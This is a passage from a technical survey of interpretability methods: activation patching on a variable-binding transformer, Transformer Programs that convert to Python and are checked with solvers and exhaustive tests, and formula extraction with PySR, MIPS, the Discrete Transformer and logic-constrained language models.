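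and lets the later layers continue from there. If the output changes to the answer for $x'$, that vector carried the relevant information. Repeating this for every position and layer gives a heatmap of where the information matters.

A program lets us predict the result of changing a variable. In the Swap example, if we changed the field at position 8 from F2 to F1 just before layer 29, position 20 would attend to the start of F1 in the new question and write F instead of J. In a trained model, a change like this would test whether a supposed variable controls the output.

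### A transformer that follows chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, applied patching to a trained network that had to carry out simple programs. Variable binding means associating a name with a value. A shortened version of one of their programs might be:

```
a = 3
b = 8
q = b
c = a
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. The chain runs from z to q to b to 8, so the answer is 8. The other two lines are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, used single letters and digits, and took one to four steps, or hops, to reach a number. Some distractors branched off the correct chain, so the model couldn't succeed by following just any chain.

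Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs. It was similar to GPT-2, with eight heads per layer, feed-forward layers, layer normalization and rotary position encodings. Nothing in the design reserved space for variables. The model ended with more than 99.9% accuracy on 49,000 test programs, after three phases of training:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
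|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | answers with a digit, but with no clear strategy |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | favours a number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | follows the chain |

The middle-phase shortcut did well because the researchers favoured long chains when generating the programs, and the number at the root of a long chain tends to come early. The model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. In the example above, the line-1 shortcut gives 3 instead of the correct 8.

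To find out how the finished model gets the answer, Wu and colleagues paired each program with a copy that differed only in its root number. In the example, 8 might become 5. They then patched vectors from the copy's run into the original run and checked whether the model's answer changed to 5. Earlier work on causal tracing had added noise to the vectors instead. Swapping the number is a more specific test, because noise can spoil an answer in many ways but is unlikely to produce a 5.

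The positions that matter depend on the program, so Wu and colleagues patched positions along the chain of assignments rather than fixed ones. In a program with the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q, the effective positions were the 8, the b in "q = b", the q in "z = q", and finally the z and the colon of the query. Over successive layers, the number moved from one right-hand side in the chain to the next.

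They also patched the outputs of single heads, using only programs in which the answer came after line 2. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. In the paper's notation, 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6:

| Step | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Transfer to the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in two hops, so these heads don't correspond one-to-one to the lines of a program. A DAT layer, by contrast, carries out a single named production.

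Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as an addressable memory, with heads that move values between positions. The patching experiments support the claim about moving values well, because the copied vector changes the model's answer to a particular new number. They are less informative about the addresses, because both runs contain the same variable names and differ only in the root number. These patches therefore can't show how a head at "q = b" finds the line that defines b, which is the comparison a program needs as its select step.

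Patching can also miss a route by which information reaches the output. In programs with four hops, the effect disappeared after the second right-hand side in the chain, although the model still answered correctly. Several positions may have carried the number at once, so that replacing any one of them left the others intact. A blank area in such a heatmap is therefore weaker evidence than a bright one.

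*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* comes with an interactive website, Variable Scope, where readers can check these results on individual programs. The site shows the patching results for the attention heads and draws each program as a graph of variables. Another page plots the model's internal scores for the correct answer and for the number on line 1, by layer and by training step. A view of the vector space shows variable names and numbers forming separate clusters during training. Unlike dat_explorer, the site has no labelled registers to show. Its variables are those of the input program, and experiments are needed to find where the model stores them.

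The patches also showed that when the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two to four hops, the number moved directly to the colon in layer 1 instead of passing along the chain. Wu and colleagues infer that training built the general mechanism on top of the old shortcut, and that the mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary. A short program that always follows the chain would match the model's output on more than 99.9% of the test programs, but it would describe the wrong computation for many of those with the answer on line 1. An accurate program would need both routes and a rule for choosing between them.

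## Transformer Programs: trained networks that convert to Python

Wu and colleagues had to find their network's variables by experiment. Friedman and colleagues instead designed networks, called Transformer Programs, that have a labelled place for every variable from the start. These are laid out like Tracr networks, but training, rather than a programmer, determines what the variables mean and which rules connect them. A script then converts the trained network into Python.

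### Slots, gates and predicates

In a Transformer Program, the residual stream is divided into slots, one for each variable. As in Tracr, a variable with $k$ possible values has a slot of $k$ entries, one for each value. The input supplies two variables, the token and its position. Each attention head writes its output to its own new slot, and no other component can write there. In a network with only attention heads, with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the stream therefore has $(2 + LH)\,k$ entries per position.

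A head has three gates, which determine the variables it uses as query, key and value. Each gate is a list of zeros with a single 1, so it selects exactly one variable. At the input, for example, the gate (0, 1) selects the position and ignores the token. The query matrix of an ordinary transformer can instead mix everything in the residual stream.

The head also has a predicate matrix that specifies which queries match which keys. This is a $k \times k$ table with a row for each query value, a column for each key value, and exactly one 1 per row. If several positions hold the matching key value, the head reads from the nearest one. If none does, it reads from the start token. This is hard attention, so the head always copies a single value. Its output is a variable with $k$ values that later components can read.

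A second type of head handles numbers by adding up the values at all matching positions. If every value is 1, the sum is the number of matches. A feed-forward layer reads two variables and writes a third, using a small neural network to learn the mapping. Two categorical variables have only $k^2$ possible inputs, so the conversion script can try them all and print the mapping as a lookup table.

The last step is a linear classifier. It has a weight for each combination of variable value and possible answer, adds up the weights that apply, and picks the answer with the highest total. These weights remain real numbers, so in their conference talk Friedman and colleagues describe the network as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier. Rules in the Python code compute the features, but the final decision depends on a table of weights.

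### Training with soft choices

Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's numbers, but a gate can't move its 1 slightly from one variable to another. Friedman and colleagues therefore store a score $\phi_i$ for each option $i$ of each gate and each row of a predicate matrix. At every training step, a method called Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores into a soft choice:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\phi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

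The $g_i$ are random noise, which gives options with lower scores a chance of getting the most weight, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose two options have scores that differ by 0.5 after the noise is added. At a temperature of 3, they get weights of 54% and 46%, so the head reads a blend of the two variables. At 0.01, the better option gets practically all the weight.

During training, the temperature falls from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data. The researchers then keep the highest-scoring option for every choice, which gives a fully discrete network that a script prints as Python. Each predicate becomes a function with one branch for each group of query values that share a key. The Python program computes the same function as the discrete network, but the soft network used during training may behave differently.

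### The learned induction program

In the simplest example, the input alternates between letters and digits and ends with a letter. The network has to output the digit that followed this letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a network with two attention-only layers, each with one head, on inputs of up to ten tokens. The best of five runs made no mistakes on the test set.

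With names changed and repetitive branches left out, the learned program is:

```
def match_1(query_position, key_position):
    if query_position in {1, 9}: return key_position == 0
    if query_position == 2:      return key_position == 1
    if query_position == 3:      return key_position == 2
    ...
previous = copy_nearest(match_1, tokens)

def match_2(token, previous):
    if token == "a": return previous == "a"
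    if token == "b": return previous == "b"
    ...
found = copy_nearest(match_2, tokens)
```

On the example, the first head produces this record:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `previous` | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The final a matches position 2, where `previous` is a, so the second head copies the 1. If the letter is new, nothing matches and the head reads the start token, which the classifier can map to "unknown". This is the induction mechanism, and training found it without any hint about the algorithm.

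In the code, position 9 reads from position 0 instead of position 8, where the previous token is. This error is harmless because position 9 is the last one in these inputs, so no later letter uses its record. Unlike the three-line program written by hand, the code lists the positions one by one, so it has no rule for an eleventh token.

### Results on short inputs

Friedman and colleagues then trained Transformer Programs on seven of the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used. The bracket tasks had inputs of up to 16 symbols and the others up to eight, while Weiss and colleagues had used up to 100. The best networks from a search over different sizes did as follows:

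| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Token accuracy (%) | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3 | 8 | 99.79 | 713 |
| Histogram | 1 | 4 | 100.0 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 3 | 4 | 98.40 | 423 |
| Sort | 3 | 8 | 99.83 | 635 |
| Most frequent | 3 | 8 | 75.69 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 8 | 99.30 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 3 | 4 | 99.09 | 733 |

Accuracy exceeds 99% on five of the seven tasks. "Most frequent", the frequency-ranking task from the RASP experiments, is clearly the hardest. The line counts were taken after an automatic tool had shortened the code, and the Dyck-1 program originally had 9,975 lines. The networks are also larger than necessary, since the RASP programs for reversing and sorting need only two layers with one head each.

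Accuracy fell when the researchers raised both the maximum input length and the alphabet size from 8 to 16. Ordinary transformers also got worse, but in the hardest setting the Transformer Program was more than 50 percentage points behind. The networks had trained on the longer inputs, so the drop reflects a failure to learn the task at that size rather than to generalize from shorter inputs.

A student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, tested networks on inputs longer than any in training. The histogram networks did about as well as they had on the training lengths, but most of the others did worse. Training on a wider range of lengths usually helped. The reversal networks failed even on the training inputs as their length approached 40 tokens.

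Friedman and colleagues also tested their method on real text with named entity recognition, in which a model labels the people, places and organizations in a sentence. To handle a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the best network learns to describe each word by four variables with 32 possible values each. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that gives each word its most common label. Both networks started from existing word vectors but otherwise learned from only about 14,000 news sentences.

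Parts of this program are easy to understand. One variable takes the same value for words such as "at" and "In". A head copies that variable from the previous word, and the classifier raises the score for "location" if the copied variable has this value. On four text classification tasks, Transformer Programs came within three points of ordinary transformers or did slightly better. Two of those tasks provide little evidence about the method, because a simple word-counting classifier scored within half a point of the program on both.

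### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Later researchers have proposed other networks made for extraction, including the Discrete Transformer of *Weights to Code* (2026). Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, stayed closer to the original design and made three changes:

- As the temperature falls, training shifts from Gumbel-Softmax to a version of sparsemax, a function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.
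- A head can mix its predicate with a continuous matching score. A small network sets the mixture according to how uncertain the predicate still is.
- Counting heads also receive information about positions, so they can work with values other than whole numbers.

In their tests, token accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81% on the double histogram and from 76.44% to 80.80% on frequency ranking. The other tasks had little room for improvement. The double histogram gain is less impressive than it looks, because the 66.78% comes from their own rerun of the original method. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for that method, which is higher than the adaptive version's 91.81%.

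The programs also became shorter. The one for frequency ranking shrank from 1,334 to 894 lines, and the one for sorting questions into types shrank from 5,520 to 827, with a small loss of accuracy. These "lines" are a count of active branches and operations, so they aren't comparable with the file lengths in the table above. On named entities, the F1 score fell from 75.8 to 75.1.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested the changes separately on frequency ranking. The new training schedule on its own lowered accuracy from 76.44% to 73.61%. But removing it from the full version lowered accuracy from 80.80% to 78.62%, so it seems to help only when combined with the other changes.

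The mixed attention conflicts somewhat with the aim of extracting discrete code, because a weighted blend of two patterns isn't an if-statement. According to Lai-Dang and colleagues, the extraction works much as before, and the blend matters mainly because it leads training to simpler predicates. The improvement may depend on the setup. A later group's implementation of the three changes averaged 65.0% on frequency ranking over five runs, compared with 81.8% for the original method.

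### Correct tokens and correct answers

That later group was Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks: the seven above, addition of one- and two-digit numbers, and addition with a letter before each digit as a hint. Earlier work had reported only token accuracy. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, for which an answer counts only if every part of it is right. The best networks scored, in percent:

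| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Reverse | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sort | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The addition network gets three quarters of the tokens right but fewer than 3% of the sums. Part of its token accuracy comes from filler symbols after the answer. Sequence accuracy, which counts only fully correct outputs, is the better measure for a program that is supposed to carry out an algorithm.

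### Seven 4s

Although the histogram program got every test input right, it fails when given seven copies of 4. It should output seven at every position, but it outputs six. The training data allowed both this symbol and this length.

In the extracted code, the counting head has a branch that matches 4s with 4s and adds one for each match, and it correctly arrives at seven. But the classifier can only output labels from one to six, because the training data happened to contain no example with the answer seven. This error is easy to find in the code, though the test score did not reveal it.

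Lee and colleagues next ran another network of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values from six symbols ($6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^7$). The network failed on 42: all six inputs with seven equal values, and 36 of the 216 in which some value occurs exactly six times. The missing label can explain at most the six failures with seven equal values, because the label six did exist. The network fails on about one input in 8,000, so a random sample of 2,000 would miss all 42 failures more than three-quarters of the time.

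To fix this, Lee and colleagues retrained the network five times with more examples of large counts, which also added the missing label. All five resulting networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. Those are all the possible inputs in this small domain, so the test proves the networks correct, which is rare for trained networks.

The same remedy didn't work for sorting. The original networks made an average of 11 errors across all 19,530 possible inputs, and a similar enrichment raised the average to 48. About 30 further training runs with different mixtures produced one network without errors. For addition, changing the mix of operand lengths and using more data raised accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%. The best addition network reached 76.30%, but it still gives 31 as the sum of 19 and 22.

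### Searching for counterexamples with a solver

Running every input is only possible if there are few of them. The alternative is a solver such as Z3, which takes a list of logical constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Lee and colleagues used existing software that translates a Transformer Program into such constraints. This translation is possible because all the network's choices are discrete and its variables have few values.

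The constraints require an input of length $n$ for which the network's rules produce a wrong output. If Z3 finds a solution, the researchers run the Python program on that input and accept it as a counterexample only if the program's output is wrong. If Z3 proves no solution exists, the program is correct on all inputs of that length, provided the translation is accurate.

Even after the improved training, six of the nine selected programs had counterexamples. For example, the reversal program has a sequence accuracy of 99.79% but turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. No errors were found in the histogram, sorting and double histogram programs on inputs of up to eight tokens, including the special tokens.

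Solving time grows quickly with input length. For the double histogram, the check took about 100 minutes at a total length of seven and had not finished after eight hours at length eight. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length. On such small domains, brute force can still be faster than the solver, but neither method establishes anything about longer inputs.

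### From a soft network to a discrete one

A Transformer Program can also solve a task during training and then lose the solution when its choices become discrete. One addition network reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50% after 71 of 500 passes through the data, but the Python program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% of the sums right. With the usual temperature schedule, the temperature would still have been about 1.3, so many of the network's choices were presumably still blends of options. Extraction picked one option from each blend, which produced a different algorithm.

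The network partly adapted as training continued, and the same run ended at 56.12%. On the double histogram task, all five runs exceeded 99.89% while the network was soft, but their final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates three sources of such losses, though for a different kind of network. Training may miss the best soft network, the best soft network may outperform every discrete one, and converting a particular soft network may change its performance. The drop from 90.50% to 14.16% is a loss of the third kind, so a soft network's high score is poor evidence that a good program can be obtained.

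Logic gate networks have the same problem because each of their units has to settle on one of 16 Boolean functions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses it by having each unit make a hard choice whenever it computes an output in training, and using the soft weights only for the gradients. The network then behaves during training much as it will after conversion. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature too quickly badly damaged learning, while a gradual schedule was reliable. Both results come from other kinds of models. In Transformer Programs, Lee and colleagues found that raising and lowering the temperature in cycles made frequency ranking worse.

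### How readable are the programs?

Some of the learned code is easy to follow. The Dyck-2 program must reject strings in which a bracket closes one of the wrong type. One head copies the previous token, a lookup table returns 13 if that token and the current one form "(}" or "{)", and a head in the next layer looks for a 13 and passes the error signal to later positions. These three steps catch only mismatches between adjacent brackets.

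The sorting program is harder to summarize. Friedman and colleagues examined a version with two layers, four heads per layer and more than 99% accuracy, which comes to about 300 lines without the classifier weights. One of its heads works like this:

```
at positions 1 and 2:  find a 1
at positions 3 to 6:   find a 4
```

If the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score of 1 near the front of the output. If it finds a 4, the classifier raises the score of 4 further back. This is a sensible guess because small numbers belong at the front, but the head doesn't compare or count numbers. The weighted sum of many such guesses nearly always gives the right order, so the program can sort well even though a reader may not find a sorting algorithm in its code.

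Friedman and colleagues argue that the programs are still interpretable because a reader can trace how information flows, set breakpoints in a debugger and study each feature as a small function. They concede, however, that the code can be complicated and unintuitive. Oosterlaar and colleagues went through the 300-line sorting program and found its logic hard to follow. They also could not draw firm conclusions from the programs they trained themselves, and they attribute this partly to their inexperience with RASP.

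The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components each. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but one program returns 4, 4, 1. The scores for the second place show what goes wrong:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 4s in the input | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
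| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program counts the 4s correctly. But the classifier's weight for this count lowers the score for 3 much more than the score for 4, so the program gives the wrong answer. This explains one error precisely, but not how the program ranks symbols, and Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithm.

A line such as "count the 4s" is easy to read, but its effect on the answer depends on weights outside the code. In one of the retrained histogram networks, a count of seven by itself favours the answer six. The program still answers correctly because it also adds up the counts at all seven positions, and the total, 49, strongly favours seven.

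Readability also limits how far one can relax the constraints. A predicate that matches each query with only one key can't express the "less than" comparison that the RASP sorting program uses. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several keys per query in preliminary tests, accuracy stayed about the same, but the programs were harder to understand.

### Expressiveness, optimization or data?

Friedman and colleagues think Transformer Programs fail mainly because training doesn't find a solution that exists, rather than because no network of that design can solve the task. They base this on the fact that they can write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many tasks.

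They tested this on reversal with inputs of up to 16 tokens. The handwritten solution follows the RASP program for reversal, with one head to find the length, a feed-forward layer for the subtraction and a second head to copy the token. Friedman and colleagues set some of these parts to the right values before training and left the others random. In three runs each, token accuracy was:

| Part that started at random | Accuracy (%) |
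|---|---|
| None of the parts below | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Variables that the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| First head's variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Second head's variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

The design can express the solution, and training can fill in the lookup table, which started at random in every run. But training fails if it also has to find the variables for even one head. Friedman and colleagues conclude that attention is harder to optimize than the feed-forward layer. The first head's predicate is a partial exception, since one run that wasn't given it still reached 99.1%.

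All five double histogram runs used the same architecture and the same kind of data, and one produced a program with 100% accuracy. The other four therefore failed because of training, not because the network was too limited.

The cause is less clear for frequency ranking. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct program with only two layers, but it needs a lookup table that grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ and $V$ symbols. With seven positions and six symbols, the table has on the order of 100,000 entries. Each feed-forward layer in the trained networks reads only two variables, so it couldn't hold this table. A smaller solution may exist, but nobody has shown that the trained networks could have expressed one.

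Their addition program needs $n + 2$ layers for numbers with $n$ digits, because it passes the carry along one digit at a time. Their bracket programs have six layers, while the main experiments used at most four. But six-layer networks didn't solve the bracket tasks either. They reached at most 97.55% sequence accuracy on Dyck-1, below the best shallower network, and 96.50% on Dyck-2, slightly above the best shallower network for that task.

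The seven 4s are a different case, because the network had learned to count to seven but the data had no label for that answer. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In frequency ranking, increasing the random examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered average token accuracy from 81.8% to 69.2%.

One way to avoid the difficulties of gradient training is to search for programs directly. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, the counting language. The method starts with some program, changes one rule at a time and usually keeps changes that reduce the number of errors or shorten the program. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. Every candidate is already a discrete program, so nothing is lost in conversion. With 1,000 strings of up to 100 symbols per task, the method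 found programs that fit all the training and test strings for 13 of 18 languages, in at most about 90 seconds each.

Jiang and colleagues also translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems whose checking tools can prove that two programs agree on inputs of every length. The Z3 checks cover only one length at a time. No method can settle this for every pair of C-RASP programs, but within the time limit theirs produced programs provably equivalent to a given reference program for 15 of the 18 languages. These programs perform a task and do not describe a trained network. Jiang and colleagues know of no way to constrain a transformer so that one could extract a C-RASP program from it after training.

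## Recovering formulas and rules from networks designed for extraction

A Transformer Program stores a learned function of two variables as a lookup table, which has no entry for values outside the training range. A formula is usually shorter and can apply to new values. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of input-output pairs. It looks for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a form someone has already chosen.

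Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, presented PySR, an open-source library whose search imitates evolution. It keeps several populations of candidate formulas, mutates and recombines them, simplifies the results and tunes their constants. It also records the best-fitting formula at each level of complexity, which it measures by counting variables, constants and operations. Suppose the inputs are two bits, $x$ and $y$, and the output is 1 if they differ:

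| Formula | Complexity | Errors on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 3 | 1 |
| $(x - y)(x - y)$ | 7 | 0 |
| $x + y - 2xy$ | 9 | 0 |

The two correct formulas agree on bits but not on other numbers. For $x = 2$ and $y = 0$, one gives 4 and the other 2, so a formula that fits the data perfectly can still be wrong on other inputs.

The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with the length of the formula. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) explains why it helps to divide the problem. If a function has two unknown parts with 1,000 candidates each, fitting them together means searching a million combinations, while fitting them separately means searching only 2,000 candidates. A network that computes each part in its own small module makes the separate searches possible.

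### MIPS and recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used symbolic regression to extract Python programs from recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state $h$:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

Their method, MIPS, first searches for a very small network that solves the task perfectly. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights without affecting the network's behaviour. This can make the extracted program much easier to read. For the sum of the last five numbers, the program stores the numbers in five variables and adds them up, whereas the program extracted without this step is full of constants such as 198 and 483.

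Next, MIPS looks for integers or bits encoded in the hidden states, which often form tight clusters. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states encode the integers $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5 as $1.5k + 0.2$. The functions $f$ and $g$ then become tables of integers or bits, and symbolic regression searches for formulas that reproduce these tables.

The network for adding two binary numbers had four clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. For each pair of digits c and d, the extracted program does the following:

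```
output = carry xor c xor d
carry  = (carry + c + d > 1)
```

This is the standard method of adding column by column. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program is correct for any binary numbers, though they had to set up the proof by hand.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks (52%). GPT-4 Turbo, the language model used for comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Much stronger models have since replaced it. The benchmark includes only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so the 52% is the success rate of the extraction alone. Some extractions failed because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong integers in the tables. Others, such as the one for finding the most frequent number, failed because the network stored continuous quantities, while MIPS assumes a finite set of states.

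### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* applies the idea to transformers. Its Discrete Transformer resembles a Transformer Program, but each variable in the residual stream is a single number instead of one of several categories.

An attention head selects one variable for its query and one for its key. It compares them using a learned encoding and a bias that depends on the distance between positions, then acts as a pointer, copying a number from one position without doing any arithmetic. Small feed-forward modules do the arithmetic, each reading two variables and writing one. The network's answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

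As in Adaptive Transformer Programs, the choices start as blends and sharpen as the temperature falls, here from 10 to 0.1. The blended network learns the task first, and its discrete version catches up slightly later. The researchers then extract a program in three steps:

1. They check whether each head nearly always reads from a fixed distance back, or from the smallest or largest value in a window of recent positions.
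2. They run PySR on the recorded inputs and outputs of each feed-forward module.
3. They start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its rule or formula until only input tokens are left.

Some heads fit neither attention pattern. The researchers found that in the benchmark tasks, their outputs were negligible or redundant. For example, one head in the network for "bitwise and" had a disordered pattern, but no later component used its output.

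### Parity of the last two bits

One task is to output 1 if the current bit and the previous bit differ, and 0 otherwise. The extracted program, lightly rewritten, is:

```
v0 = current bit
v1 = previous bit     (head 1, fixed offset 1)
v2 = previous bit     (head 2, fixed offset 1)
v3 = 3.57 * (v0 - 0.41) * (v1 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*v3 + 0.17*v0 + 0.10*v2 + 0.07*v1
```

On the four possible inputs, it gives:

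| Current bit | Previous bit | `v3` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

If $x_t$ is the current bit, substituting `v1`, `v2` and `v3` into the last line gives

$$y_t \approx 0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01.$$

The small deviations come from printing the coefficients to two decimal places. The simplified program is $y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$.

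The formula is correct, but it is limited evidence about how the network computes. Any function of two bits can be written as $a + bx + cy + dxy$, so a formula of this form was certain to fit. The module doesn't multiply its inputs. It adds up the outputs of a few neurons, and PySR's formula is fitted only to the results.

The program for a running total modulo 3 makes the difference clearer. At each step, a module reads the previous result and the new number. If $s$ is their sum, PySR's formula for the module is equivalent to

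$$\frac{1.25}{s + 0.59} + \frac{1.05}{s - 2.53} - 1.69.$$

After the final weighted sum, the program's output is:

| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The formula has no remainder operation. It is a curve through the five points that occur when the inputs are 0, 1 or 2, and it fails at the next point. It also goes to infinity near $s = 2.53$, which a small network of this kind cannot do. The program therefore matches the network's answers on the task but does not describe the function inside the module.

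### Results and changed constraints

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Both methods failed on balanced parentheses, binary division by 3 and a magnetic field simulation. The Discrete Transformer also reached only 99% on binary addition, which MIPS had solved. The researchers left out tasks such as detecting palindromes, whose rules have no fixed-size formula in basic operations, so the benchmark favours the method.

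Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can also handle continuous quantities. On five tasks involving such quantities, the root-mean-square error of its programs ranged from 0.0000004 for an exponential moving average to 0.009 for the height of a falling object.

Some programs work at only one input length. To compute a running total, the model reads ten numbers and then writes ten results. Its program adds the latest result to the value nine positions back, which is the next number to include. With 20 inputs, that number would be 19 positions back, so the program would fetch the wrong one. Writing out each result also makes the parity of a whole string easy to compute, as in the scratchpad experiments with RASP-L.

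The researchers then changed the architecture to see whether the algorithm would change. To find the larger of two successive numbers $a$ and $b$, the normal network uses a feed-forward module to compute $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, which equals $a$ if $a$ is larger and $b$ otherwise. When they removed the feed-forward modules, an attention head learned to point at the larger number instead. For a simulated spring, the usual program is $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. They blocked access to the two latest results, and the network learned

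$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}.$$

This is the same rule after one substitution, since $y_{t-1} = y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$. Users who want a particular form of equation may find this control helpful, but it also means that an extracted program partly reflects the designer's choices.

Limiting each module to two inputs can hinder learning. A network with two layers failed to learn the parity of the last three bits, with an error of 0.47, about the same as always answering 0.5. Modules with three inputs solved it. Two-input modules in successive layers could in principle solve it by combining two bits and then adding the third, so training apparently failed to find a solution that the design allows. In larger networks, several heads often learned the same thing, which made the programs longer. With four layers, four heads and four modules per layer, the program for adding the last two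 numbers had 78 lines, until a penalty on the output weights reduced it to 22.

### Language models with named operations

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, July 2026) tries a looser version of this approach on language models. It gives many of the network's units a fixed logical form, so a reader knows which operation each one performs, but not necessarily what it operates on. The method doesn't extract a complete program.

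In an attention head, Oskin restricts each entry of the value vector to between 0 and 1, so that it can represent how strongly some feature is present. The full model computes two sets of such entries, $A$ and $B$, and combines them:

- "A and B" is $A \cdot B$.
- "A and not B" is $A \cdot (1 - B)$.

If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.2, these are 0.18 and 0.72. The queries, the keys and the matrix that writes the head's output remain unrestricted. In an earlier design, Oskin instead tied each head's output to words in the vocabulary, and the heads' outputs became constant regardless of context.

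The feed-forward layer uses the same two operations, which Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, had introduced a month earlier. It also has units with a short memory:

$$E_t = \max(M_t,\ \gamma E_{t-1}).$$

Here $M_t$ is the strength of a feature at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a learned rate of forgetting. One unit responds to verbs such as "turning" and raises the score of "into". In "turning them into", the signal has to last through "them". With the typical half-life of 1.5 tokens, about 63% of it is left by then. The network learned this readable rule through ordinary next-word training.

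The models have 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each design once. Either 25% or 50% of the feed-forward layer has the logical form, and the rest consists of ordinary neurons. Two tests compare them with a standard model: LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and BLiMP, where it has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. For the most readable versions, the results after one and two passes through the training data were:

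| Model | Passes | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 25.4 | 109.4 | 80.7 |
| 25% logical | 1 | 24.7 | 115.7 | 80.6 |
| 50% logical | 1 | 26.1 | 109.9 | 79.8 |
| Standard | 2 | 27.5 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 25% logical | 2 | 26.4 | 98.2 | 80.9 |
| 50% logical | 2 | 26.2 | 94.6 | 79.3 |

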